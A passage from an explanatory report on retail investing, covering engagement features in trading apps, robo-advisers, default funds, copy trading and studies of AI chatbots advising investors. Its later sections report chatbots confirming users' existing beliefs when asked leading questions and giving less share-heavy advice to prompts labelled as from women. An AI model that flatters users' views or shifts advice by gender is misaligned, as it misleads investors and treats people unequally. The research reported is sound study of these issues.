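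*Playing the market*, by Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, fills some of these gaps with real trading records from several British platforms, linked to customers' credit files. Customers of apps with many engagement features had significantly worse returns than customers of apps with few. They were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to have large losses, even after adjusting for demographic differences. They were younger, more often male and more likely to be in financial distress. The researchers warn that this does not show that the features caused the losses. People who want to gamble may choose apps with more of these features.

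Studies of push notifications come closer to showing cause and effect. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam studied a large broker that sent customers messages about big price moves and company results. According to the OSC's summary, trades that followed a message had leverage 19 percentage points higher than other trades, or about $19 more exposure per $100 of the customer's own money. The effect was strongest among men, the young and the inexperienced. Moss found that notifications about price moves of 5% raised retail trading on Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards.

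Brokers send such messages when something has happened to a share, so some customers may be responding to the event itself. But people in the British experiment traded more even though the notifications contained nothing that could improve a trade. Messages alone can therefore prompt trades, although the increase was only 11%.

### Recommendations that rank funds by past returns

Apps can also steer people who buy funds. In *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) studied 12,441 customers of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies, which also sells investment funds. When a customer looked at a fund, the page showed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year.

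The researchers compared funds ranked third to fifth, which appeared on the page, with those ranked sixth to eighth, which did not. Appearing on the page raised a fund's purchases by 5.6%. Funds ranked fourth drew no more purchases than those ranked fifth, and funds ranked sixth no more than those ranked seventh, so the increase came from the recommendation, not from a slightly better rank. Purchases rose by about 4% among customers with low income, little education and high debts, and by about 2% among the others.

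Customers in the poorer and less educated group, but not others, also did less research when they bought a recommended fund. They spent about a minute less on each fund they looked at, mainly because they spent less time studying similar funds.

The evidence that customers lost money by following the recommendations is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that recommended funds returned 0.89 basis points less while customers held them, or 89 cents less on $10,000. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter, unless the unit is a misprint.

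Zhu and colleagues also argue that recommended funds did worse afterwards, but their figures don't show whether those funds earned less than the others after customers bought them. Within three months, the average one-year return fell from 56.9% to 33.9% for recommended funds and from 45.5% to 31.0% for the others. But a one-year return measured three months later still includes nine months from before the recommendation, and the recommended funds had further to fall because the platform had picked them at a high point. Ranking by past returns clearly influenced customers' choices, but any harm was probably slight, since they were mostly choosing between similar funds.

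### Prompts that might help

The same techniques can encourage better habits. The OSC describes an American finance app that scores customers' diversification and suggests investments to fill the gaps. By the company's own evaluation, people who used the tool had portfolios twice as diversified as those who did not. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because people who care about diversification are more likely to look at their score.

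Another company showed customers the tax they would owe before they confirmed a change to their portfolio. Those who saw a tax bill of $5 or more were 62% less likely to go ahead. This figure also compares people in different situations, but the prompt gave customers a relevant fact while they could still act on it.

A screen can also do harm through what it emphasises, even when every figure on it is correct. Frydman and Wang studied Chinese brokerage customers before and after a display change that made the price they had paid for a share more prominent. The customers' disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers, grew by 17%. Prompts about diversification, fees and tax therefore look more promising than prompts about recent gains, although no large randomised trial in real accounts has compared them.

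### Why brokers want activity

Payment for order flow earns a broker money each time a customer trades, whether or not the trade is a good one. At Robinhood's rate of about 0.2 cents a share, a customer who buys 100 shares and keeps them for a year brings in 20 cents. A customer who places a 100-share order on each of the year's 252 trading days brings in about $50.

Small accounts strengthen this incentive. Robinhood had about 13 million customers in 2020 and $81 billion in their accounts the following year, or about $6,000 each. Schwab had a similar number of customers but held about $300,000 for each. A yearly charge of 0.25% would earn Robinhood about $16 from its average customer and Schwab about $750. A brokerage would struggle to run on $16 a year per customer, but it can profit from customers who trade often. In early 2020, Robinhood's customers traded 40 times as many shares as Schwab's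 for each dollar in the average account.

This does not prove that Robinhood designed its features to make people lose money. Brokers also earn interest on customers' cash and on loans, and a customer who has lost everything stops trading. Payment for order flow is not the only motive for encouraging trades. British regulators have treated it as incompatible with their rules since 2012, yet British apps also use notifications and prize draws. Apps that earn money from the spread or currency conversion gain from each additional trade too.

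### What regulators have done

Massachusetts regulators acted first, filing a complaint in December 2020 that accused Robinhood of "aggressive tactics to attract inexperienced investors" and of using gamification to encourage constant trading. Robinhood had given new customers a free share, which they revealed by scratching off an image like a lottery ticket. The company challenged the state rule behind the case, which requires brokers to act in customers' best interests, but the state's highest court upheld it in 2023. In January 2024, Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and change its engagement practices in a settlement that also covered a data breach.

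In August 2021 the SEC asked for public comment on digital engagement practices. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest whenever they used predictive technology to guide or influence investors. An app that learned which messages led to the most trades would have been an obvious target. Industry critics objected that the definition of predictive technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, less than a year before Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents.

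Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required American brokers to put the customer's interest first when they recommend a trade. The rule is less useful against a list that every customer sees, because such a list may not count as a recommendation. Zhu and colleagues note that platforms in both the United States and China rank products by past returns partly because the law restricts personalised advice. Rules meant to protect investors from bad advice have thus encouraged platforms to show everyone the same recent winners. The OSC recommends that regulators consider whether such features resemble recommendations, and whether to limit points, lists of top-traded shares and social feeds.

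The European Union instead restricted how brokers earn money. A 2024 law banned payment for order flow, and the last national exemptions ended on 30 June 2026. The ban removes one reason for brokers to encourage trading but does not restrict how their apps are designed.

Britain regulates app design more directly. Its Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale, requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm. FCA guidance says firms should not design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. Firms must also test whether their products suit the people they are meant for. The FCA said in June 2024 that it would keep trading apps under review. A later review found that all the firms it examined recognised the need for care with notifications and similar features, but some had no adequate way of checking whether customers understood high-risk investments, according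 to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*.

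## Robo-advisers, default funds and copy trading: handing the decision over

Rules on app design are meant to protect customers who choose their own investments. Customers can also leave the decision to a formula, an employer or another trader. If retail investors lose money mainly through their own picks and trades, handing over the decision should help them, provided the new decisions are better.

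### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser builds and rebalances a diversified portfolio by fixed rules. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, did this in 2015. New clients answered a questionnaire about their age, income, savings and what they would do in hypothetical investment situations. Wealthfront used the answers to give each client one of 20 risk scores, from 0.5 to 10. Each score had its own portfolio of ten exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) holding shares, bonds, property and commodities.

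Most robo-advisers choose the weights with a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. In its basic form, the method finds the mix of funds that maximises

Expected return − ½ × A × variance

where A is higher for more cautious clients. If the only choices are cash and one share fund, the best share of savings to put in the fund is its expected return above cash, divided by A times its variance. Suppose the fund should beat cash by 5% a year and has a volatility of 16%, so that its variance is 0.0256. A client with an A of 3 should hold 65% in the fund, and one with an A of 6 should hold 33%. With ten funds, the calculation also uses how they move together, and so favours funds that tend to fall at different times.

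The robo-adviser then keeps the portfolio near its target weights. Suppose a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20% while bonds stay flat. Shares now make up 64% of the $11,200 portfolio, so the robo-adviser sells $480 of them and buys bonds to restore the 60% target. Many investors find it hard to sell investments that have just risen, but the robo-adviser does it for them.

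Wealthfront's clients had little say over which funds they held. The company allocated less to shares for older clients and more for wealthier ones. It charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones, so it did not earn more when clients traded more.

### An Indian tool that left the last click to the customer

Some robo-advisers only recommend trades. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied one that an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. The tool loaded a customer's own shares, could add up to 15 heavily traded ones, and calculated the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio over the previous three years. It then showed the current and proposed portfolios side by side, and the customer could place all the trades with one click. The median user used the tool only once.

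Users were similar to other customers in age and sex, but they had more money with the broker and traded more. The researchers therefore compared each user's results in the month before and the month after they first used the tool.

The effect depended on how many companies a customer already owned. People with one or two roughly doubled that number on average. Their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. People with more than ten sold some of their holdings, paid more in trading fees and earned no better returns. Across all users, trading fees rose by 155 rupees a month, or about 15%. If that increase lasted a year, it would cost 0.17% of the average user's portfolio of 1.1 million rupees.

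The tool helped the people who most needed to diversify, those with shares in only one or two companies. But even with one-click trading, only about 38% of them held shares in more companies a month later.

The disposition effect also weakened, as the gap between customers' rates of selling winners and losers fell from about 2 percentage points to about 1.4. Part of the drop may have come from the tool's own trades, which didn't depend on what customers had paid for their shares and so would have reduced the bias even if customers had learned nothing.

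### Who answered the phone

People might have turned to the tool just when they were planning to change their portfolios anyway. To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used a sales campaign in which the broker asked its human advisers to phone clients and help them try the tool. The researchers made a difference-in-differences comparison between clients who picked up and used the tool during the call and clients the advisers tried to reach on the same day who did not answer.

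This works even if the campaign did not pick clients at random, since advisers chose both groups in the same way. But whether a client answers the phone must be unrelated to how their portfolio is about to change.

The comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. The reached group included only clients who agreed to use the tool, while the missed group included people who would have refused. Clients who were already thinking of trading may have been more willing to try it. The adviser's call might also have prompted trades, though D'Acunto and colleagues point out that advisers often called clients about other things.

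Clients with fewer than five shares again bought shares in more companies, and the bias towards selling winners fell again, but the drop in volatility disappeared. Clients reached by phone beat those who were not reached by 3.1 percentage points in one month, whereas the simple before-and-after comparison showed an improvement of 0.5 points. Spreading money over a few more companies could hardly raise returns that much, so chance or a difference between the groups probably explains most of the gap.

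The evidence is therefore better for diversification than for returns. D'Acunto and colleagues report the same split in the version they published in 2019, with gains for undiversified investors and more trading by those already diversified.

### Moving customers into index funds

A service that also carries out its advice can change portfolios much more. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied more than 55,000 customers of the fund company Vanguard who had managed their own money until they joined its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. A human adviser first explained the plan. Once the customer accepted it, Vanguard traded automatically and reviewed the portfolio every quarter.

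| Average customer | One month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Fund money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Portfolio in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Portfolio in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Portfolio in shares | 56% | 59% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Trades per month | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The fall in trading is partly an artefact, because many customers rearranged their accounts just before joining. Rossi and Utkus therefore measured performance by comparing portfolios six months before joining with those six months after. Expected return above cash fell slightly, from 3.2% to 3.0% a year, while volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16%, from 0.33 to 0.38.

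Customers also paid Vanguard up to 0.30% a year for the service. Adding this fee to the cost of the funds raises the total from 0.23% to 0.40%, or by $850 a year on $500,000. The expected returns come from a model of how each holding moves with the world market, and the model seems to leave out costs. Subtracting costs from the average expected returns shrinks the improvement in return per unit of risk from about 12% to about 4%. The service also saved customers about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450.

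The gains varied widely among customers. Those who had held no shares gained the most, and their Sharpe ratio rose by nearly 0.3. The gain was small for those who already had more than 40% of their money in shares. Most customers had little room to improve, since they were 64 years old on average, had a median of about $400,000 invested, and already owned many index funds.

Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, because customers chose to join. That choice matters less here than in the studies of trading apps, since Vanguard's algorithm set the new portfolios. But it is still hard to know what customers would have done on their own, or whether other investors would gain as much. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

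The results from Germany are similar, except on fees. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, studied clients of a large retail bank before and after the bank introduced a robo-adviser. Clients who used it took more risk, diversified more, held more index-tracking funds and paid lower investment fees. Bank customers with expensive funds can save money by switching, while Vanguard's customers already had cheap funds.

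### What happened when the minimum fell to $500

Wealthier people have always been able to pay for portfolio management. On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront cut its minimum account size from $5,000 to $500. The old minimum was about 30% of the typical American household's liquid assets (cash, savings and investments that are easy to sell).

Reher and Sokolinski used the cut to test whether the minimum had kept people out. They compared middle-class households, which they define as those with liquid assets between $1,000 and $42,000, with richer households, for whom little had changed. The middle-class share of new clients rose from about 15% to 31%. Before the cut, more than half of Wealthfront's middle-class clients had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, which suggests they would have preferred to put in less. This pattern vanished after the cut. Households with less than $1,000 did not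 join in greater numbers.

Advertising does not appear to explain the jump. Wealthfront spent more on it in richer areas, and the increase among middle-class clients was no larger where it advertised more.

Reher and Sokolinski estimated the benefit by comparing 1,913 portfolios that people had uploaded to Wealthfront's free advice tool with what Wealthfront would have held instead. Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher and a Sharpe ratio about 0.3 higher. In a model of lifetime saving, access to the service was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the new clients. People over 55 gained 1.7% and those under 35 gained 0.6%, because younger people would mostly have saved up the $5,000 anyway.

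The modelled gain falls by about 70% if Wealthfront's portfolios are no better diversified than the clients' own. Removing the portfolios' extra bond exposure reduces it by a similar amount. The gain from bonds is estimated from returns between 1960 and 2017, and future returns may be lower.

Reuter (2022), in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, cautions against extending results from such a self-selected group to everyone who could have joined. Reher and Sokolinski think the average person would gain more, because the clients they studied were probably more sophisticated. They also expect the average person to be less likely to sign up.

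### Default funds

Defaults, the arrangements that apply to people who do nothing, are the clearest case of portfolios improving without investors becoming better informed. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan in 1998, while letting anyone opt out. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

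Most of those enrolled also kept the company's default 3% contribution and money market fund, which is safe but earns little. Some would probably have saved more or held shares if they had signed up on their own. How well a default serves savers therefore depends on the judgement of whoever sets it. American rules adopted in 2007 steered employers towards diversified defaults such as target-date funds, which move from shares to bonds as retirement approaches.

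Sweden allows a direct comparison between a default fund and people's own choices. In 2000 it let workers invest a small part of their pension contributions in any of 456 funds, and the government encouraged them to choose for themselves. About two-thirds did. According to a 2004 study by Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler, their portfolios had 48% in Swedish shares and 4% in index funds. The default fund had 17% in Swedish shares and 60% in index funds. It charged 0.17% a year, compared with an average of 0.77% for the funds people chose.

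In the first three years, the default fund lost 30% and the average self-chosen portfolio lost 40%. Part of the gap was bad luck, since many people had picked technology funds shortly before the bubble burst. But the difference in fees was known in advance, and it would cost someone with 100,000 kronor in the plan 600 kronor a year whatever the market did.

Defaults raise participation more than they raise total savings. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues estimated from nine American plans that automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6% of income in the long run. Many employees change jobs and withdraw the money when they do. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but a good default can reach people who would never ask for advice, because so many people stay with the default.

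### Unbiased advice that few people used

Good advice may do little if customers have to ask for it and act on it themselves. For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest brokers, which offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. About 5% accepted. They were more likely to be male, older, richer and more experienced than the rest, so the people who most needed advice were the least likely to accept it. Those who accepted hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios barely became more efficient.

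The benefit to the average customer offered such advice is

share who accept × share who follow it × gain from following it

If a quarter of the 5% who accepted had followed the advice and gained one percentage point a year, the average gain across all 8,000 customers would have been about 0.01 points. If 86% of people stay in a default fund that adds 0.2 points a year to their returns, the average gain is about 0.17 points, more than ten times as much.

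The customers may have had reasons to ignore the advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that it would have helped, but the customers could not be sure of that beforehand, and many had probably met advisers who were selling something. Rossi and Utkus conclude that financial advice works only if it is carried out automatically. Their study partly supports this, but only 31% of the people who had shown an interest in Vanguard's service joined it. A chatbot that answers questions but does not act still leaves its user to carry out the advice.

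### Copying other traders

Copy trading also carries out decisions automatically, but the decisions come from another investor. Platforms such as eToro show how well their users have done and let others copy their trades. Millions of people have used these platforms, and one copy-trading app now sells a portfolio run by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, ran an experimental asset market in which some participants could see how successful others had been, and some could also copy them directly. Seeing others' success made participants take significantly more risk, and the option to copy increased their risk taking further. The published version concludes that copy trading leads to excessive risk taking.

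A ranking by past returns tends to put risk takers at the top even if nobody has any skill. Suppose 1,000 traders each have an expected return of zero. The yearly returns of 500 careful traders have a standard deviation of 10%, and those of 500 risky traders have a standard deviation of 40%. A trader needs to gain about 34% in a year to reach the top tenth. About 100 of the risky traders will do so, and usually none of the careful ones. Someone who copies one of these leaders the next year has an expected return of zero, with a standard deviation of 40%.

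The experiment shows how copy trading can go wrong, but not how often it does. Real users can copy someone with a diversified portfolio or spread their money over several traders. A ranking that adjusted for risk would remove much of the problem in the example, though an option seller who collects steady premiums could still look safe for years.

### When handing over the decision helps

Robo-advisers and the Swedish default fund put people's money in broad, cheap funds, using rules that did not depend on recent performance. Human advisers often fail to do this. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people posing as clients to American advisers, who encouraged them to chase past returns and recommended actively managed funds, even to those who arrived with a cheap, diversified portfolio. In *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and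 Behavioral Biases* (2017), Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues found that advisers at a large Swiss bank reduced some of their clients' biases but worsened the results of the clients' share trades.

How an adviser is paid can turn a sound rule against the client. An adviser on commission gains from selling expensive funds, and a service that charges no fee may make money in another way. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee, but kept between 6% and 29% of clients' money in cash, which its own bank lent out at a profit. In 2022 it agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled clients about this. If 10% of a portfolio sits in cash earning 1% while the rest earns 6%, the client gives up 0.5% of the portfolio a year, twice Wealthfront's fee, in exchange for slightly less risk.

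How much control clients should keep is harder to judge. The Indian broker's customers approved every trade, and those who were already diversified traded more without doing better. But in experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A robo-adviser that allows no changes may therefore protect its clients better but attract fewer.

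Default funds largely avoid this trade-off. Employees can leave one at any time, but doing so takes effort, and few do. Someone who copies traders can also leave at any time, but the platform keeps showing them other traders who have recently done better.

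## AI assistants that advise investors

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model that answers questions and gives advice but leaves its users to place trades themselves. It can therefore improve decisions only if its advice is sound and people act on it. The German broker's customers who accepted free, unbiased advice hardly followed it. Most researchers have studied these two conditions separately, either by grading chatbots' answers or by giving volunteers advice and recording what they did with it.

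### What investors ask

Many retail investors already consult chatbots. In a survey of 836 retail investors in Britain by the research firm Opinium, 54% had used AI to find information about investments (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg 2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*). *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 retail investors, nearly half of whom were using generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret financial information.

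Frank Ecker, Fan Wu and colleagues examined more than 1.7 million questions about shares put to one of China's largest AI platforms. According to HEC Paris, investors used the platform to get context for companies' announcements. CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* says chatbots appeal to investors because they reduce mental workload by combining complex data and tailoring the result to the person asking.

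How much a chatbot can improve an investor's decision depends partly on the question. Someone who asks about one company's results has already narrowed the choice to that company, much as Robinhood's customers chose among the shares they had noticed. A clear explanation of the results may make the investor more confident in the purchase without making it a better one. The chatbot can more easily suggest a diversified fund when someone asks how to save for retirement.

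### Conversations matched to trades

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, could see which of these happened among customers of Mezzi, an American service that shows people all their investment accounts in one place. In November 2024 Mezzi added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, which receives details of the customer's portfolio along with the question. Baldinger had about 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and the same customers' trades and holdings at all their linked brokers and retirement plans. Customers asked about particular securities, the balance and risk of their portfolios, retirement planning and taxes.

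*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes the results in detail, but Gupta supervised the research. Customers asked about buying a fund in only 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When customers did not mention a particular share, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. So the assistant was not simply agreeing with its users, a tendency in chatbots that researchers call sycophancy.

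Baldinger measured the effect on purchases with a staggered difference-in-differences design. Customers started using the assistant in different months, so she could compare those who had just started with those who had not started yet.

Suppose that among people who start using an AI assistant in March, index funds rise from 30% of purchases beforehand to 42% in the months afterwards. Among people who haven't started, the share rises from 31% to 35% over the same period. The estimated effect is 12 − 4, or 8 percentage points, because the other 4 points of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

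Baldinger estimates that using the assistant raised index funds' share of new purchases by 7.6 percentage points, from about a third to about two-fifths. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The shift appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still present nine months later. Customers also bought cheaper funds, and the part of their purchases' volatility that came from individual companies fell by 11% to 14%.

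The customers' return loss from poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points a year on average and by 1.01 points for less diversified portfolios. By comparison, the median Swedish household in Calvet and colleagues' study had a return loss of 1.17% a year. Return loss is calculated from a model of expected returns, so the fall does not show that customers earned more in the months after they began asking for advice.

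### Did the advice cause the purchases?

People may open an advice tool in the month they decide to sort out their savings. If so, they would have bought more index funds even without the tool. Comparing them with people who started using it later cannot remove this effect, because they make the decision and ask their first question at the same time.

Mezzi's changes to its own product offer a better test. In December 2025 the company rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question, to encourage recommendations of specific securities, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. According to Gupta, the share of answers that explicitly recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of funds in customers' purchases rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by the same amount. Customers did not make these changes, so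 a sudden wish to put their finances in order cannot explain the pattern.

Some of the movement in purchases could be seasonal, because Americans often sell shares for tax reasons in December and make new retirement contributions in January. Recommendations also fell by 27 points and rose by only 15, but purchases moved by the same amount both times. The test is still good evidence that the recommendations influenced purchases, but not of how strong the influence was.

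Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them would have bought the fund anyway, but the figure is high for financial advice, and Gupta credits personalisation. Customers were more likely to follow answers that mentioned their own holdings, while mentioning their lives or preferences made no detectable difference. This is a correlation, but evidence from the Indian robo-adviser, which also started from customers' own shares, gives it some support. About 38% of the robo-adviser's least diversified users held more companies a month later.

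### Who used the assistant, and who paid for it

In *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), chief executive Manish Jain says Mezzi's typical customer is between 40 and 70 and has a net worth of more than $1 million. These customers had also linked their accounts to a service that promises advice, so they were probably readier to take it than most investors. First-time investors who open a trading app for excitement may ignore a suggestion to buy an index fund. But the least diversified customers gained most from Mezzi's assistant, and there are probably many more poorly diversified investors outside Mezzi than in it.

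Wealth also affects whether the service is worth its price. Mezzi's App Store page lists a free tier, limited to ten AI insights a month, and paid advice from $399 a year. The next table applies Baldinger's two estimates to portfolios of different sizes.

| Amount invested | Yearly gain at 0.43% | Yearly gain at 1.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $86 | $202 |
| $50,000 | $215 | $505 |
| $100,000 | $430 | $1,010 |
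| $1,000,000 | $4,300 | $10,100 |

An average user needs about $93,000 invested for the benefit to cover the subscription, and a poorly diversified user needs about $40,000. Someone with $20,000 would do better with the free tier, or with a general chatbot and an index fund.

Mezzi has little reason to encourage trading. It says that it charges only a membership fee, takes no commission or share of customers' assets, and receives nothing from the funds it recommends (Mezzi 2026). It can see customers' accounts but cannot trade in them, and as a registered investment adviser it has a legal duty to act in their interest. Mezzi acknowledges on its website that subscriptions also create conflicts, since a company that depends on memberships gains when people feel they need continuing advice. A broker that earns money from each order would have different reasons for adding a chatbot, so Baldinger's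 results may not apply to a broker's chatbot.

Mezzi gave Baldinger the data, with customers' identities removed. She worked for the company as an unpaid contractor and had no financial interest in it. Few others could have supplied the data, because AI companies see conversations and brokers see trades, but hardly anyone sees both. However, other researchers need Mezzi's permission to check the work, and a company whose assistant had harmed its customers would have been less likely to share its records. Mezzi now uses the research in its advertising. Its App Store page cites an NYU study as showing a 15% improvement in users' risk-adjusted returns, and customers could easily mistake this modelled improvement for money already earned.

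### Following a chatbot's advice for forty years

Baldinger's customers could follow the advice on some purchases and ignore it on others. Choukhmane and colleagues asked what would happen to people who always followed a chatbot's advice about saving, spending and investing. They recruited 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, and had them write prompts that described their finances and asked for help. Researchers usually write such prompts themselves, but a finance professor's prompt may get better advice than an ordinary saver's.

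The team then simulated people from age 22 until, at the latest, 89, with retirement at 65. Wages, job losses and market returns varied at random, within ranges drawn from American data. The simulation repeated the same steps for each year of a person's life:

1. Pick a prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status.
2. Replace the figures in it with the simulated person's own wages and savings.
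3. Send it to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
4. Use the model again to turn the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. Apply those amounts, add a year of random events and start again.

They compared the outcomes with those of a standard economic model of lifetime saving. In such models, people try to keep their spending steady, so they save while they earn, draw on their savings when they lose a job, and run them down in retirement.

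The advice was close to the theory's broad principles. Over 99% of the simulated people invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, with only a few percent in single shares, gold or cryptocurrency. Nearly everyone over 30 built up a sizeable reserve, and the proportion in shares fell after 45. Most respondents' actual behaviour was further from the theory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

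The details of the advice were weaker. GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb and hardly adjusted its advice when someone's income or investments changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and simulated retirees spent too little. After the market rose, the recommended portfolio drifted towards shares, whereas a robo-adviser would have sold some.

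The questions were part of the problem. When the researchers wrote their own prompt, which mentioned portfolio theory and fully described the person's situation, the advice on spending came closer to the model, but the advice on rebalancing did not improve. So an ordinary user would get better advice on spending by asking a fuller question, but would still have to remember to rebalance.

The simulation assumes that people follow the advice every year, which few would do, and that the chatbot stays the same for decades, although companies replace their models within months. It is good evidence of the quality of the advice the chatbot gave in response to ordinary questions in early 2026, but it doesn't show what people did with that advice.

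### Different advice for different people

Simulated people who followed the model's answers to men's prompts retired with about 5% more wealth than those who followed its answers to women's. The gaps were similar between prompts by people with high and low financial literacy, and between prompts by people who had and had not asked an AI for financial advice before. The model recommended fewer shares to women and to people with low financial literacy, and less saving to people who had not asked an AI for financial advice before.

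To find out why men and women got different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and added a randomly chosen label, such as "I am a man". The label alone accounted for a third of the difference in how much the model recommended investing in shares. The other two-thirds came from differences in what men and women wrote.

A woman who writes that she dislikes risk should get a more cautious answer, and some of the difference in prompts may reflect this preference. The effect of the label is harder to defend because the questions were identical.

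Studies disagree about whether chatbots treat men and women differently. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found no sign of gender discrimination. The profiles stated each investor's attitude to risk, so the models had less need to infer it from gender. This may be why the results differ from those of Choukhmane and colleagues, which are probably closer to what happens in practice because people often leave this information out.

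The advice also depends on which chatbot an investor uses. Researchers asked seven widely available chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and portfolio mix. Quartz (2026) reports that the recommendations were inconsistent, and that some changed with the race or gender of the person in the prompt. The advice wasn't necessarily incorrect, according to University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, so two people could get different answers that were both defensible.

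A tool that helps all investors can still widen the gap between them. Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and colleagues gave people either the transcript of a company's earnings call, in which managers discuss the latest results, or a ChatGPT summary suited to the reader's level of sophistication. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, reports that the summaries made forecasts of the next year's earnings 18% more accurate among sophisticated readers and 7% more accurate among the others. Suppose sophisticated readers had missed by 10 cents a share and the others by 12 cents. If the percentages describe the fall in error, their errors would shrink to 8.2 and 11.2 cents, and the gap would grow from 2 cents to 3.

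The least diversified investors gained most in Baldinger's data, which seems to contradict this, but the tasks are different. Forecasting one company's earnings still depends on the reader's skill, and a summary gives a skilled reader more to work with. Buying an index fund doesn't take that skill, so a customer who follows advice to buy one gets the same diversification as an expert.

### Why some researchers got riskier portfolios

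Philipp Winder, Christian Hildebrand and Jochen Hartmann found much less favourable results in *Biased Echoes* (2025). They asked language models for investment advice and scored the resulting portfolios on five kinds of risk: concentration in one country, concentration in one industry, chasing recent trends, reliance on active investment, and high fees. The portfolios were riskier on all five, and prompts designed to correct these biases only partly helped.

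The age of the models probably explains some of the disagreement. Winder and colleagues tested models available by 2024 or early 2025, whereas Choukhmane and colleagues used GPT-5.2. Fieberg and colleagues found that larger models responded better to an investor's circumstances, which also suggests that advice improves as models do. But no one has asked old and new models the same questions and scored the answers the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

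The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Winder and colleagues compared the advice with a broadly diversified benchmark, while Baldinger compared customers with their own earlier behaviour. An assistant can recommend a worse portfolio than the benchmark and still improve on what its user would have bought. The same advice can also score well on one measure and badly on another. Mezzi's assistant most often recommended Vanguard's VTI, a fund that holds the whole American stock market. It has very low fees and invests in thousands of companies, but it would score badly on a measure of concentration by country. Fieberg and colleagues also found signs that chatbots favour investors' home markets.

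The results also depend on the request. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models for daily share recommendations and got undiversified portfolios of companies in the news. Models tend to recommend shares when asked for them, but Mezzi's customers mostly got funds when they asked open-ended questions.

*The Double-Edged Mind*, the experiment in which a chatbot drew people into the stock market but also confirmed their beliefs, shows how users can lead a chatbot towards the answer they want. According to CXO Advisory, participants first saw only the names of the investments and chose between an ordinary exchange-traded fund, a similar fund that selected companies on environmental and social criteria, and cash. They could then revise their choice, some after consulting Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not identified to them. People who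 chose a fund received its return at the end, so they had a reason to choose well.

A tool that answers the exact question someone asks could explain both the higher participation and the confirmed beliefs. A search engine returns pages by many writers, some of whom will disagree with the searcher, while a chatbot gives one answer, which a leading question can bias. Confirming people's beliefs was fairly harmless in the experiment because both funds were diversified, but investors could lose much more money if they believed that one company's shares were about to double.

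Mezzi's customers asked about shares far more often than about funds but still received many recommendations to buy funds, so a leading question does not always determine the advice. Mezzi also sent the model the customer's whole portfolio, which it could weigh against the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small, fast model from early 2025, and a newer one might disagree with users more. The tests so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

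### Whose advice people follow

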